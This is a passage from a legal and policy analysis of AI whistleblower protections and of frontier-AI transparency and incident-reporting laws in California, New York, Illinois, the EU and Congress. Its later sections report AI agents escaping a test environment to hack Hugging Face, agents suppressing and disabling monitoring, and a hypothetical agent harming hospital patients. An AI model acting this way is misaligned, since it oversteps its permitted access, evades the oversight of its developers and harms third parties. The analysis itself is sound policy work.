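The last choice, who has to prove the employer's motive, can decide a case because employers seldom write down that they dismissed someone for speaking up. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, a few weeks after she had opposed a product launch and warned about risks to children. The company denied any connection and accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right, and that uncertainty hurts whichever side has to prove the motive.

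### California's choices in SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its whistleblower chapter adds to section 1102.5, which still applies, so a Californian employee may have two routes to protection.

The new chapter protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Nobody yet knows how many people that includes. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives a broad reading that includes anyone working on information security, since the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading includes only the safety team, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risk. LawAI expects a court may have to decide.

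The employer must also be a frontier developer. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have crossed the computing threshold. Companies don't always publish how much computing they use, so an employee at another company might not know whether the chapter applies.

A covered employee can report a breach of SB 53's transparency duties, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The employee can also report "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" (statute text from FindLaw) if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. This second ground was new to California and does not require a breach of law.

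The danger must be a catastrophic risk, meaning a material and foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with no meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

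The chapter covers more models than the rest of SB 53. Its own definition of catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) reproduces, refers to a "foundation model", while the transparency duties refer to a "frontier model". A foundation model needs no minimum amount of computing, so an employee of a frontier developer can report a danger from one of the developer's smaller models, as SB 1047 would also have allowed.

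The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a danger or a breach. LawAI considers this standard, which matches California's general law, friendly to whistleblowers. An engineer who misreads a test result can still be protected if the mistake was reasonable.

The employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that it includes members of Congress. The chapter doesn't expressly protect anyone who goes to the press, even if the danger is imminent. It also doesn't list the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives companies' incident reports, as a recipient, although an employee can report a breach of law to any government agency under section 1102.5.

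The developer may not make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents these reports. This addresses part of what happened at OpenAI in 2024, since an agreement could no longer stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General. But Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public, and this chapter wouldn't have protected him in doing so.

Employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages, seek an injunction and recover their legal fees if they win. The Labor Commissioner can also fine the employer up to $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. LawAI contrasts the fine with the $1 million maximum for other breaches of SB 53 and thinks a lawsuit is more likely to deter employers.

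The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The burden of proof then shifts to the employer, which must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. This standard is stricter than the ordinary civil one, which requires only that a party's account be more likely true than not.

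### The anonymous internal channel

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run a process for covered employees to raise concerns anonymously. Its design closely follows SB 1047. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes the same monthly updates for the person who reported and quarterly summaries for officers and directors not accused in the report.

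Employers also have to tell staff, including new hires and remote workers, about their rights. A company can do this by giving everyone written notice once a year and having them acknowledge it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

The quarterly summary may be the most useful part of the process, because it takes a concern past managers who might prefer to suppress it. But the statute requires only a "reasonable" process and doesn't specify who should run it. LawAI notes that a company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive who might be the subject of a complaint. The law also doesn't expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report, which would be quick if only a dozen people can use the channel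 and the report describes a particular test.

An employee can use the anonymous reporting channel with a belief held "in good faith", but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause". A researcher who sincerely believes, on little evidence, that a model is dangerous may therefore submit a report, but she has no claim under the chapter if the company identifies and dismisses her.

The public will learn little about individual cases. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. The Attorney General may pass the reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised totals every year.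 Until the first totals appear, there is no official count of how many people have used the law.

### How the protected group shrank

The March 2025 version of SB 53 covered employees in general and some contractors. The enacted law limits the danger ground to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents, and contractors can use neither ground. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the bill's late amendments.

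The drafters did widen the chapter in another way, by lowering the threshold from a risk to more than 100 people in the March text to more than 50 in the final law. Covered employees could therefore report somewhat smaller dangers, although the final law covered fewer people.

The same late amendments gave companies a defence for false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which reduced the number of breaches an employee might find. They also took risk assessments for models in internal use out of public view, and the state now receives only confidential summaries. Few people outside the company can notice an error in those summaries, so it matters more that employees can report one.

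These cuts to the chapter came despite unanimous votes in the spring. Votes on an early draft are poor evidence of support for a provision if its opponents have not yet focused on it.

The exclusion of contractors matters because AI companies often hire them for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. LawAI considers the exclusion a particularly serious limit. It suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but a contractor deciding whether to call the Attorney General could not be sure of that outcome.

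### New York and the EU

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, appears to have no whistleblower section. Law firms' summaries disagree about this, perhaps because an early draft had one. Workers in New York can still rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, a general statute that already provides much of the protection that California had to add.

Section 740 protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who are not themselves employers. They can report a breach of law or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. Workers normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger. The section has no special rule on the burden of proof.

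Connecticut and Illinois also legislated on AI whistleblowers in 2026.

The European Union has a general Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, which member states implement through their own laws. It protects people who report breaches they learn of through their work, including the self-employed and the staff of contractors and suppliers, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation at work because of the report. LawAI regrets that SB 53 does not cover family members, since spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

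The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Someone with reasonable grounds may report to their employer or a public authority. They may also go public in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities have failed to act or there is an imminent danger to the public interest. This is close to what the "right to warn" signatories wanted. If a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer has to justify what it did.

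### The federal bill

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors. Its definition of an employer has no computing or revenue threshold and includes almost anyone in business who pays for work. The definition could cover a hospital that uses diagnostic software as well as a frontier developer, though the bill excludes ordinary products that contain AI, such as word processors.

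The bill allows reports on three subjects:

- a breach of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that might let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.

The second subject covers the employer's failure to respond to a danger and, read strictly, excludes the danger itself. An employee who finds a serious flaw and reports it to a regulator the same day might therefore struggle to identify any failure. The bill reduces this problem by protecting reports that the employee reasonably believes qualify. The employee would still be safer having first told the company and received a poor answer.

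Under the bill, workers could report to a regulator, law enforcement, the US Attorney General, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to act. Like SB 53, the bill gives no express protection for going to the press. Workers could not sign away their rights, and the bill would void any agreement requiring private arbitration before they could seek relief.

A worker would first file a complaint with the Department of Labor. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes this option as protection against the long delays common in administrative cases, and says the time limit for a claim is at least three years. That seems right for the lawsuit but not for the complaint, which the bill sends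 through the procedure in an aviation safety statute. That procedure normally allows only 90 days from the retaliation, so a worker who relied on the three-year figure might file too late and lose the claim.

A worker who won their case would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal fees. Someone who earned $400,000 a year and spent 18 months out of work would receive $1.2 million for lost pay, before interest. The bill doesn't mention equity, which Kokotajlo stood to lose, but a court might award it as compensation or as "any other appropriate remedy". The burden of proof is much like California's.

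| Choice | California, SB 53 | New York, section 740 | Federal bill, S. 1792 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Staff responsible for critical-incident risk; other employees under general law | Employees and individual contractors | Employees and individual contractors | People who learn of a breach through work, suppliers' staff included |
| What they may report | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breach of the transparency duties | Substantial and specific danger; breach of law | Failure to respond to such a danger; breach of federal law; security lapse | Breach of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act |
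| How sure they must be | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds |
| To whom | Attorney General, federal authority, manager, colleague who can investigate | Supervisor; public body, usually after telling the employer | Regulator, police, Congress, supervisor, colleague who can act | Employer or authority; the public in limited cases |
| Main remedies | Damages, injunction, legal fees | Reinstatement, lost pay, other damages | Reinstatement, double lost pay, damages, legal fees | National law decides |
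| Burden of proof | Moves to employer once worker shows a link | No special rule | Moves to employer once worker shows a link | Employer must rebut a presumption |

### One danger, two workers

In a hypothetical case, a large frontier developer is about to release a model. A freelance tester and a staff risk manager both find that the model gives expert-level help with producing a pathogen, and both reasonably think an attack could kill hundreds of people. The company has run every test in its safety framework and described the results accurately. Its executives consider the risk acceptable. Both workers tell their managers and then a government body that the relevant law recognises, and the company ends both contracts.

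In California, the risk manager has a strong case because assessing such risks is part of her job, the danger is large enough, and she reported it to a permitted recipient. The tester told the same official the same thing but has no protection under the chapter unless a court decides he was really an employee. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect him either, because he is a contractor and the company broke no law. SB 1047 would have covered both of them.

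Section 740 protects both in New York, provided that the tester works for himself and employs nobody.

If Congress passed S. 1792, both could argue that the company had failed to respond appropriately to the danger. The company would answer that it had studied the risk and made a judgement. A court would then have to decide what response was appropriate without a federal safety standard for frontier models.

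The example hardly works under EU law, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A company that knowingly released this model without adequate safeguards would probably be breaking the law, and the tester and the risk manager could both report the breach if they worked in the EU.

Small changes to the facts give different results. If the likely toll were 40 deaths or injuries and little property damage, California's danger ground would protect neither worker. If the tester worked for an outside evaluation company, the federal bill would stop that company from punishing him. But the developer might not count as his employer, because it doesn't pay him directly, and nothing in the bill's text would stop it from dropping the evaluation company.

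### Grassley's attempt to pass the bill

S. 1792 went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, which Senator Chuck Grassley doesn't chair. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office publicised a letter from 22 groups asking the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to back the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered text nearly identical to S. 1792 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation.

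In late September Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a measure without debate or a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), dated 5 November, describes the bill as still pending. It does not name an objector, so little can be inferred about who opposed the bill or why. A senator can object to the procedure, or to the absence of some unrelated measure, without disliking the bill.

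The bill will expire if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so Grassley will lose the chair of the Judiciary Committee. This may not hurt the bill much, since half of its original sponsors are Democrats. The bill could also pass before January as part of the defence bill, and members of Congress were still pressing for additions to that bill in November.

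AIWI (2026), a group that works with AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to pass the bill, ideally after strengthening it to match best practice elsewhere.

### How narrow should protection be?

Critics of California's chapter mainly object that it covers too few people and sets too high a threshold for the danger. LawAI argues that this threshold will discourage people who ought to speak. AI risks are new and hard to quantify, and an employee may have good reason to think a model dangerous without knowing whether it would hurt 30 people or 3,000. Because the harm must also come from a single incident, a model might contribute to hundreds of deaths at different times and places without creating a "catastrophic risk" as the statute defines it.

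The law also leaves out some very large dangers because of how they arise. For example, a model's attack on a power grid can qualify only if no person directed it, however much damage it does.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues doubt that current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. Escape from the developer's control is one of the three routes in California's definition, but the employee would also have needed grounds to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An accurate forecast of the incident would probably not have met that threshold.

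There are also serious arguments for limiting who is protected. The people responsible for handling critical incidents are usually the best placed to judge them, as LawAI concedes, so a narrow law may produce better-informed reports. A wide one might overwhelm a small government office with complaints from people who have seen one alarming output and know little about the safeguards around it. Employers also worry that someone who expects to lose their job for poor work could file a report first and force the company to justify the dismissal by clear and convincing evidence.

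Another objection is that "danger" is too vague for a company to know what it has to tolerate. Sayidali and colleagues answer that federal law has for decades protected government employees who report "substantial and specific" dangers. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court interpreted that phrase by considering how likely the harm was, when it might occur and how serious it would be. These tests would exclude a general fear that AI will end badly. They suit a claim about a particular model and a particular weapon reasonably well, though experts dispute how likely such an attack is.

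Trade secrets are a harder problem because a tester may know in detail how a model works and may later work for a competitor. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people, including contractors, who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover a worker who reports a danger that breaks no law, and that worker may face a trade-secrets claim even where a whistleblower statute would protect their job.

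The concern about secrets is a good reason to limit who receives a report and how they handle it, as California does. It is a weaker reason to exclude contractors, because the tester and the risk manager in the example know the same secret and would give it to the same official. Cost is a stronger argument for excluding contractors, since companies routinely end contracts and would have to defend more of those decisions. The companies won on this point in California, so the law leaves out many of the people who test the models.

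### When there is no duty to breach

A law can protect the person who reports a danger without giving the official who receives the report the power to act on it. LawAI raises this concern about SB 53. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal body has established authority over these risks. In the example, the risk manager would keep her legal rights, but the company could still release the model.

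The Attorney General could also send the employee's report to the Legislature, which might pass a law, or to a federal agency with more expertise. Under S. 1792, the employee could report directly to a congressional committee, which can hold hearings and demand documents. The company may change its plans once its directors learn that an employee has contacted the state. But each of these outcomes depends on someone choosing to act, and a model can be in use long before a new law takes effect.

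Whistleblower protection works better when the law gives the company specific duties. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must follow its published safety framework, report critical safety incidents on time and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who sees it fail in one of these duties can report the breach without estimating how many people might die, because the casualty threshold applies only to some of the underlying duties and not to breaches as such. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of law, not only covered employees. The Attorney General can then sue the company.

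For most of a developer's staff, then, the transparency duties provide more protection than the new ground for reporting dangers. A bill with only whistleblower protection would have helped fewer people and given the authorities less to enforce. This is a reason not to separate the components completely, although they need not all be in the same bill. California could have passed the transparency duties a year later, and section 1102.5 would have automatically covered employees who reported breaches of them.

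Whistleblower groups made a similar argument in December 2025, when more than a dozen members of what they called the whistleblower community urged Congress to reject preemption, the displacement of state AI laws by federal law, in that year's defence bill. They warned in a letter, published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), that preemption would remove the safety standards that states had begun to set. According to MacKenzie, in *Whistleblower Community Calls on Congress to Reject AI Law Preemption*, they also argued that Congress should not offer federal whistleblower protection in exchange for the loss of state AI laws. In 2026 a House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, did combine whistleblower protections with a three-year freeze on state AI laws.

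Joining whistleblower protection to safety duties is politically risky, though, as Utah's House Bill 286 showed in 2026. The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue and required public safety plans and incident reports. In February, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

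## Transparency reports become law, July 2025 to 2026

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and public computing, and its transparency duties came later. By July 2025 it required large developers to publish a safety protocol, publish a transparency report on each model they released, and tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days. The California Assembly's analysis of that version called it a "light-touch approach" and noted that it set no standards for the safety protocols. A developer only had to explain whether and how it dealt with catastrophic risk.

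Legislators later narrowed these duties, as they did the whistleblower section. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the late amendments, the protocol became a "frontier AI framework" that only large frontier developers had to write, while smaller developers had to produce a less demanding transparency report. Some events also became reportable only if they caused harm, a change that mattered a good deal in the summer of 2026.

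Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The act has no start-date clause, and Californian statutes without one normally take effect on the following 1 January.

### The duties in SB 53

As enacted, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) gives some duties to every frontier developer and others only to large ones. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to train using more than 10^26 operations, so it can have that status before the model exists. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so a company can also cross the threshold by improving an older model.

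The safety framework is the central document, and only large frontier developers have to write one. It must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards against that risk, the review of those safeguards before release or extensive internal use, the role of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased weights. It must also cover models used only in-house, including the risk that one circumvents human oversight.

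The company must publish the framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This seems to let a company lower a safeguard, release a model under the revised framework and explain the change a few weeks later.

The statute lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the company decide how to address each one. For example, a framework must describe the company's approach to outside assessors, but the statute sets no minimum number of assessments.

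Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report needs only the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. These items don't show whether the model is dangerous. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can publish all of this in a system card.

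Giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as a release, and neither does using it inside the company. A model that a company keeps for its own research may therefore never have a public report. But a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the OES must restrict them to staff who need to see them.

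No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The defence for reasonable statements made in good faith covers both bans.

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for the unredacted protocol. SB 53 has no such clause, so the Attorney General must rely on general powers of investigation.

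All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the OES, and members of the public may report them too. The definition covers four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
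- a frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

The developer normally has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which might be the police.

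Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under these provisions, and only from large frontier developers. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and avoid false statements, but the act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

| Duty or penalty in SB 53 | Which developers | Who receives the information |
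|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large only | Public |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | Public |
| Risk summaries in the transparency report | Large only | Public |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Large only | OES, in confidence |
| Critical safety incident reports | All frontier developers | OES, in confidence |
| No false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Not applicable |
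| No false statements about following the framework | Large only | Not applicable |
| Civil penalties | Large only | Not applicable |

The most important omission from SB 53 is a duty of care. The Legislature wrote in its findings that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care". Unlike SB 1047, however, the act has no operative section requiring it. A company that assesses a serious risk, describes it accurately and releases the model anyway violates the act only if its own framework prohibited the release.

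### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. She had negotiated an amendment that brought the act closer to SB 53, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts and lowered the fines, but kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

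Published summaries disagree about when the act takes effect. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives 1 July 2027 and lists an audit duty. The New York State Assembly's version of the amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets the date at 1 January 2027 and contains no audit duty.

Much of that text repeats SB 53 word for word, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, but the differences strengthen the state's position. A new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the act and can make rules, including ones that require further reporting. A large developer must file a statement with the office identifying its owners and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. It must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, while SB 53 requires a description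 of how it "approaches" them. The developer also needs the office's agreement to set its own schedule for internal-use summaries.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework duty and an annual compliance audit start a year later. Illinois also wants the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, so that others can check companies' claims more easily.

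From January 2027, a large developer's transparency report in Illinois must summarise the assessments it made under its framework, but Illinois won't require a framework until 2028. This gap should matter little in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

| Feature | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework from 1 January 2028 |
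| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
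| First annual summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

All three states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own. New York would still require copies of the federal reports. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits.

### One incident, three deadlines

Suppose an AI agent running on a frontier model escapes its developer's control and disables hospital equipment, and a patient is hurt. This is a critical safety incident in all three states because the developer lost control of the model and someone was injured. The developer discovers the incident at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027.

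California's 15 days, counted in the usual way from the day after discovery, end on Tuesday 16 March. The 72 hours in New York and Illinois end on Thursday 4 March at 09:00. In every state, if the agent is still active and the developer sees that other patients are in imminent danger, the developer must warn an appropriate authority by Tuesday 2 March at 09:00.

These dates assume that the developer learned everything on Monday morning, which is unlikely. An engineer might have seen logs on Friday 26 February at 09:00 that already supported a reasonable belief that the agent had caused the injury, and the company might have spent the weekend confirming it. The Illinois reporting period starts when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief, so the deadline would be Monday at 09:00, just when the company felt sure. California's period starts on "discovering" the incident,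 a word the act doesn't define, so the company could argue that it didn't discover the incident until Monday.

New York's 72-hour period runs either from a determination that an incident has occurred or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has, and the text doesn't specify which governs. A regulator would presumably choose the earlier, since the reasonable-belief wording would otherwise add very little, but a developer's lawyer might argue for the later.

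The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the number of days allowed. A company that takes three weeks to decide what happened might still report on time in California, while a deadline that starts at reasonable belief gives it a reason to investigate quickly. Reports filed sooner will contain more mistakes, but all three laws let developers amend them.

### What the first year produced

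OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of Fortune's reporting, the framework calls for assessing every new model in four risk categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each category gets a level from one to three, which determines the safeguards the company has promised to apply.

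The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI breached SB 53 at least three times in 2026. It says OpenAI published no levels for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, and that the system cards for these models had no sections matching the four categories. OpenAI denies breaking the law. It assessed the models under a different document, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI says the newer document explains how those practices line up with regulatory requirements.

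OpenAI's answer is plausible for cyberattacks, where it rated Astra "critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. The answer is weaker for loss of control. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment of that risk, although the Frontier Governance Framework names it. A large developer's transparency report must summarise the results of assessments made under its framework, and a report that leaves out a risk category can hardly do that for it. Much would depend on which document or combination of documents a court treated as OpenAI's framework under the act.

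If a court found one breach for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. The maximum for the same three breaches would be $7 million under either New York's or Illinois' rules.

The Midas Project had made a related complaint in February 2026 about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also act on their own over long periods.

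One advocacy group made these allegations, and none has led to a reported penalty under SB 53. The state's confidential records may contain more. The OES doesn't have to produce its first anonymised summary of incidents until January 2027, so a lack of public incident reports in 2026 is poor evidence that companies filed none.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face looked like the kind of event that legislators had created incident reporting for. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards.

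But California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had made the break-in public itself on 21 July. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the event fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules.

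The definition mostly supports the state. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but reports mention no death or injury and do not suggest damage near the $1 billion that would make the event a materialised catastrophic risk. The clause on access to weights also requires an injury.

The clause on deception is harder to dismiss, because it requires no actual harm. Agents that escape from a test environment have subverted their developer's controls, though perhaps without deceiving anyone. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI, since a test of hacking skill isn't designed to make agents deceive their own developer. The escape must also have demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the company is the first to judge whether it did. If the agents hid what they were doing, there is a decent argument that OpenAI should have reported the incident.

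A later disclosure fits this clause better. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so the public might not know whether OpenAI had reported these events to the OES.

SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover the Hugging Face break-in. Its incident list included autonomous behaviour and failed controls even if nobody was hurt, though OpenAI could still have disputed whether the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Wiener told Pho that replacing SB 1047 with a narrower bill had been a mistake.

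The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would not have helped, because both states copied California's definition of an incident and a 72-hour deadline applies only to events that meet it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that the European Union's reporting duty also depends heavily on one contested definition, and that OpenAI did not report a separate incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of shared software.

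Bommasani and colleagues had suggested starting with a short list of events, and a broader definition could easily overwhelm a small state office with reports of agents that briefly misbehaved. But the act is supposed to produce evidence before a catastrophe, and three of its four incident categories require injury or harm. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare to teach them enough. The Hugging Face break-in was a near miss, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it to the state.

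In August, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company said the law should require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

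That wording closely describes what happened at Hugging Face, but it would do little about an agent that disabled its developer's monitoring and left other companies alone. It also treats the stage of development as the main gap, which is only partly right. SB 53's incident duty already covers unreleased models once their training has passed 10^26 operations, and the reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use. A model that escaped earlier in its training might fall outside the act, but most of the definition also requires that the agents' victims suffer injury or very large losses.

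### The state's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, did not need a reportable incident to act. He announced a formal investigation in September 2026 and then served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information, according to *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

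On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. His office alleged that the company had "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has tested the allegations.

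Press accounts give two legal grounds, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim, but the accounts mention no such claim.

The older law gives the state some advantages. SB 53's transparency chapter allows only civil penalties, while Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The order he seeks would make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53 doesn't directly require these measures of a company whose framework doesn't promise them.

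Bonta is seeking much smaller fines, of $2,500 per violation. His office says the Hugging Face attack was one of at least 80 cyber incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If 80 incidents counted as one violation each, the fines would total $200,000, a fifth of the maximum for one breach of SB 53. But a court could count violations in other ways, for example by the number of misleading statements.

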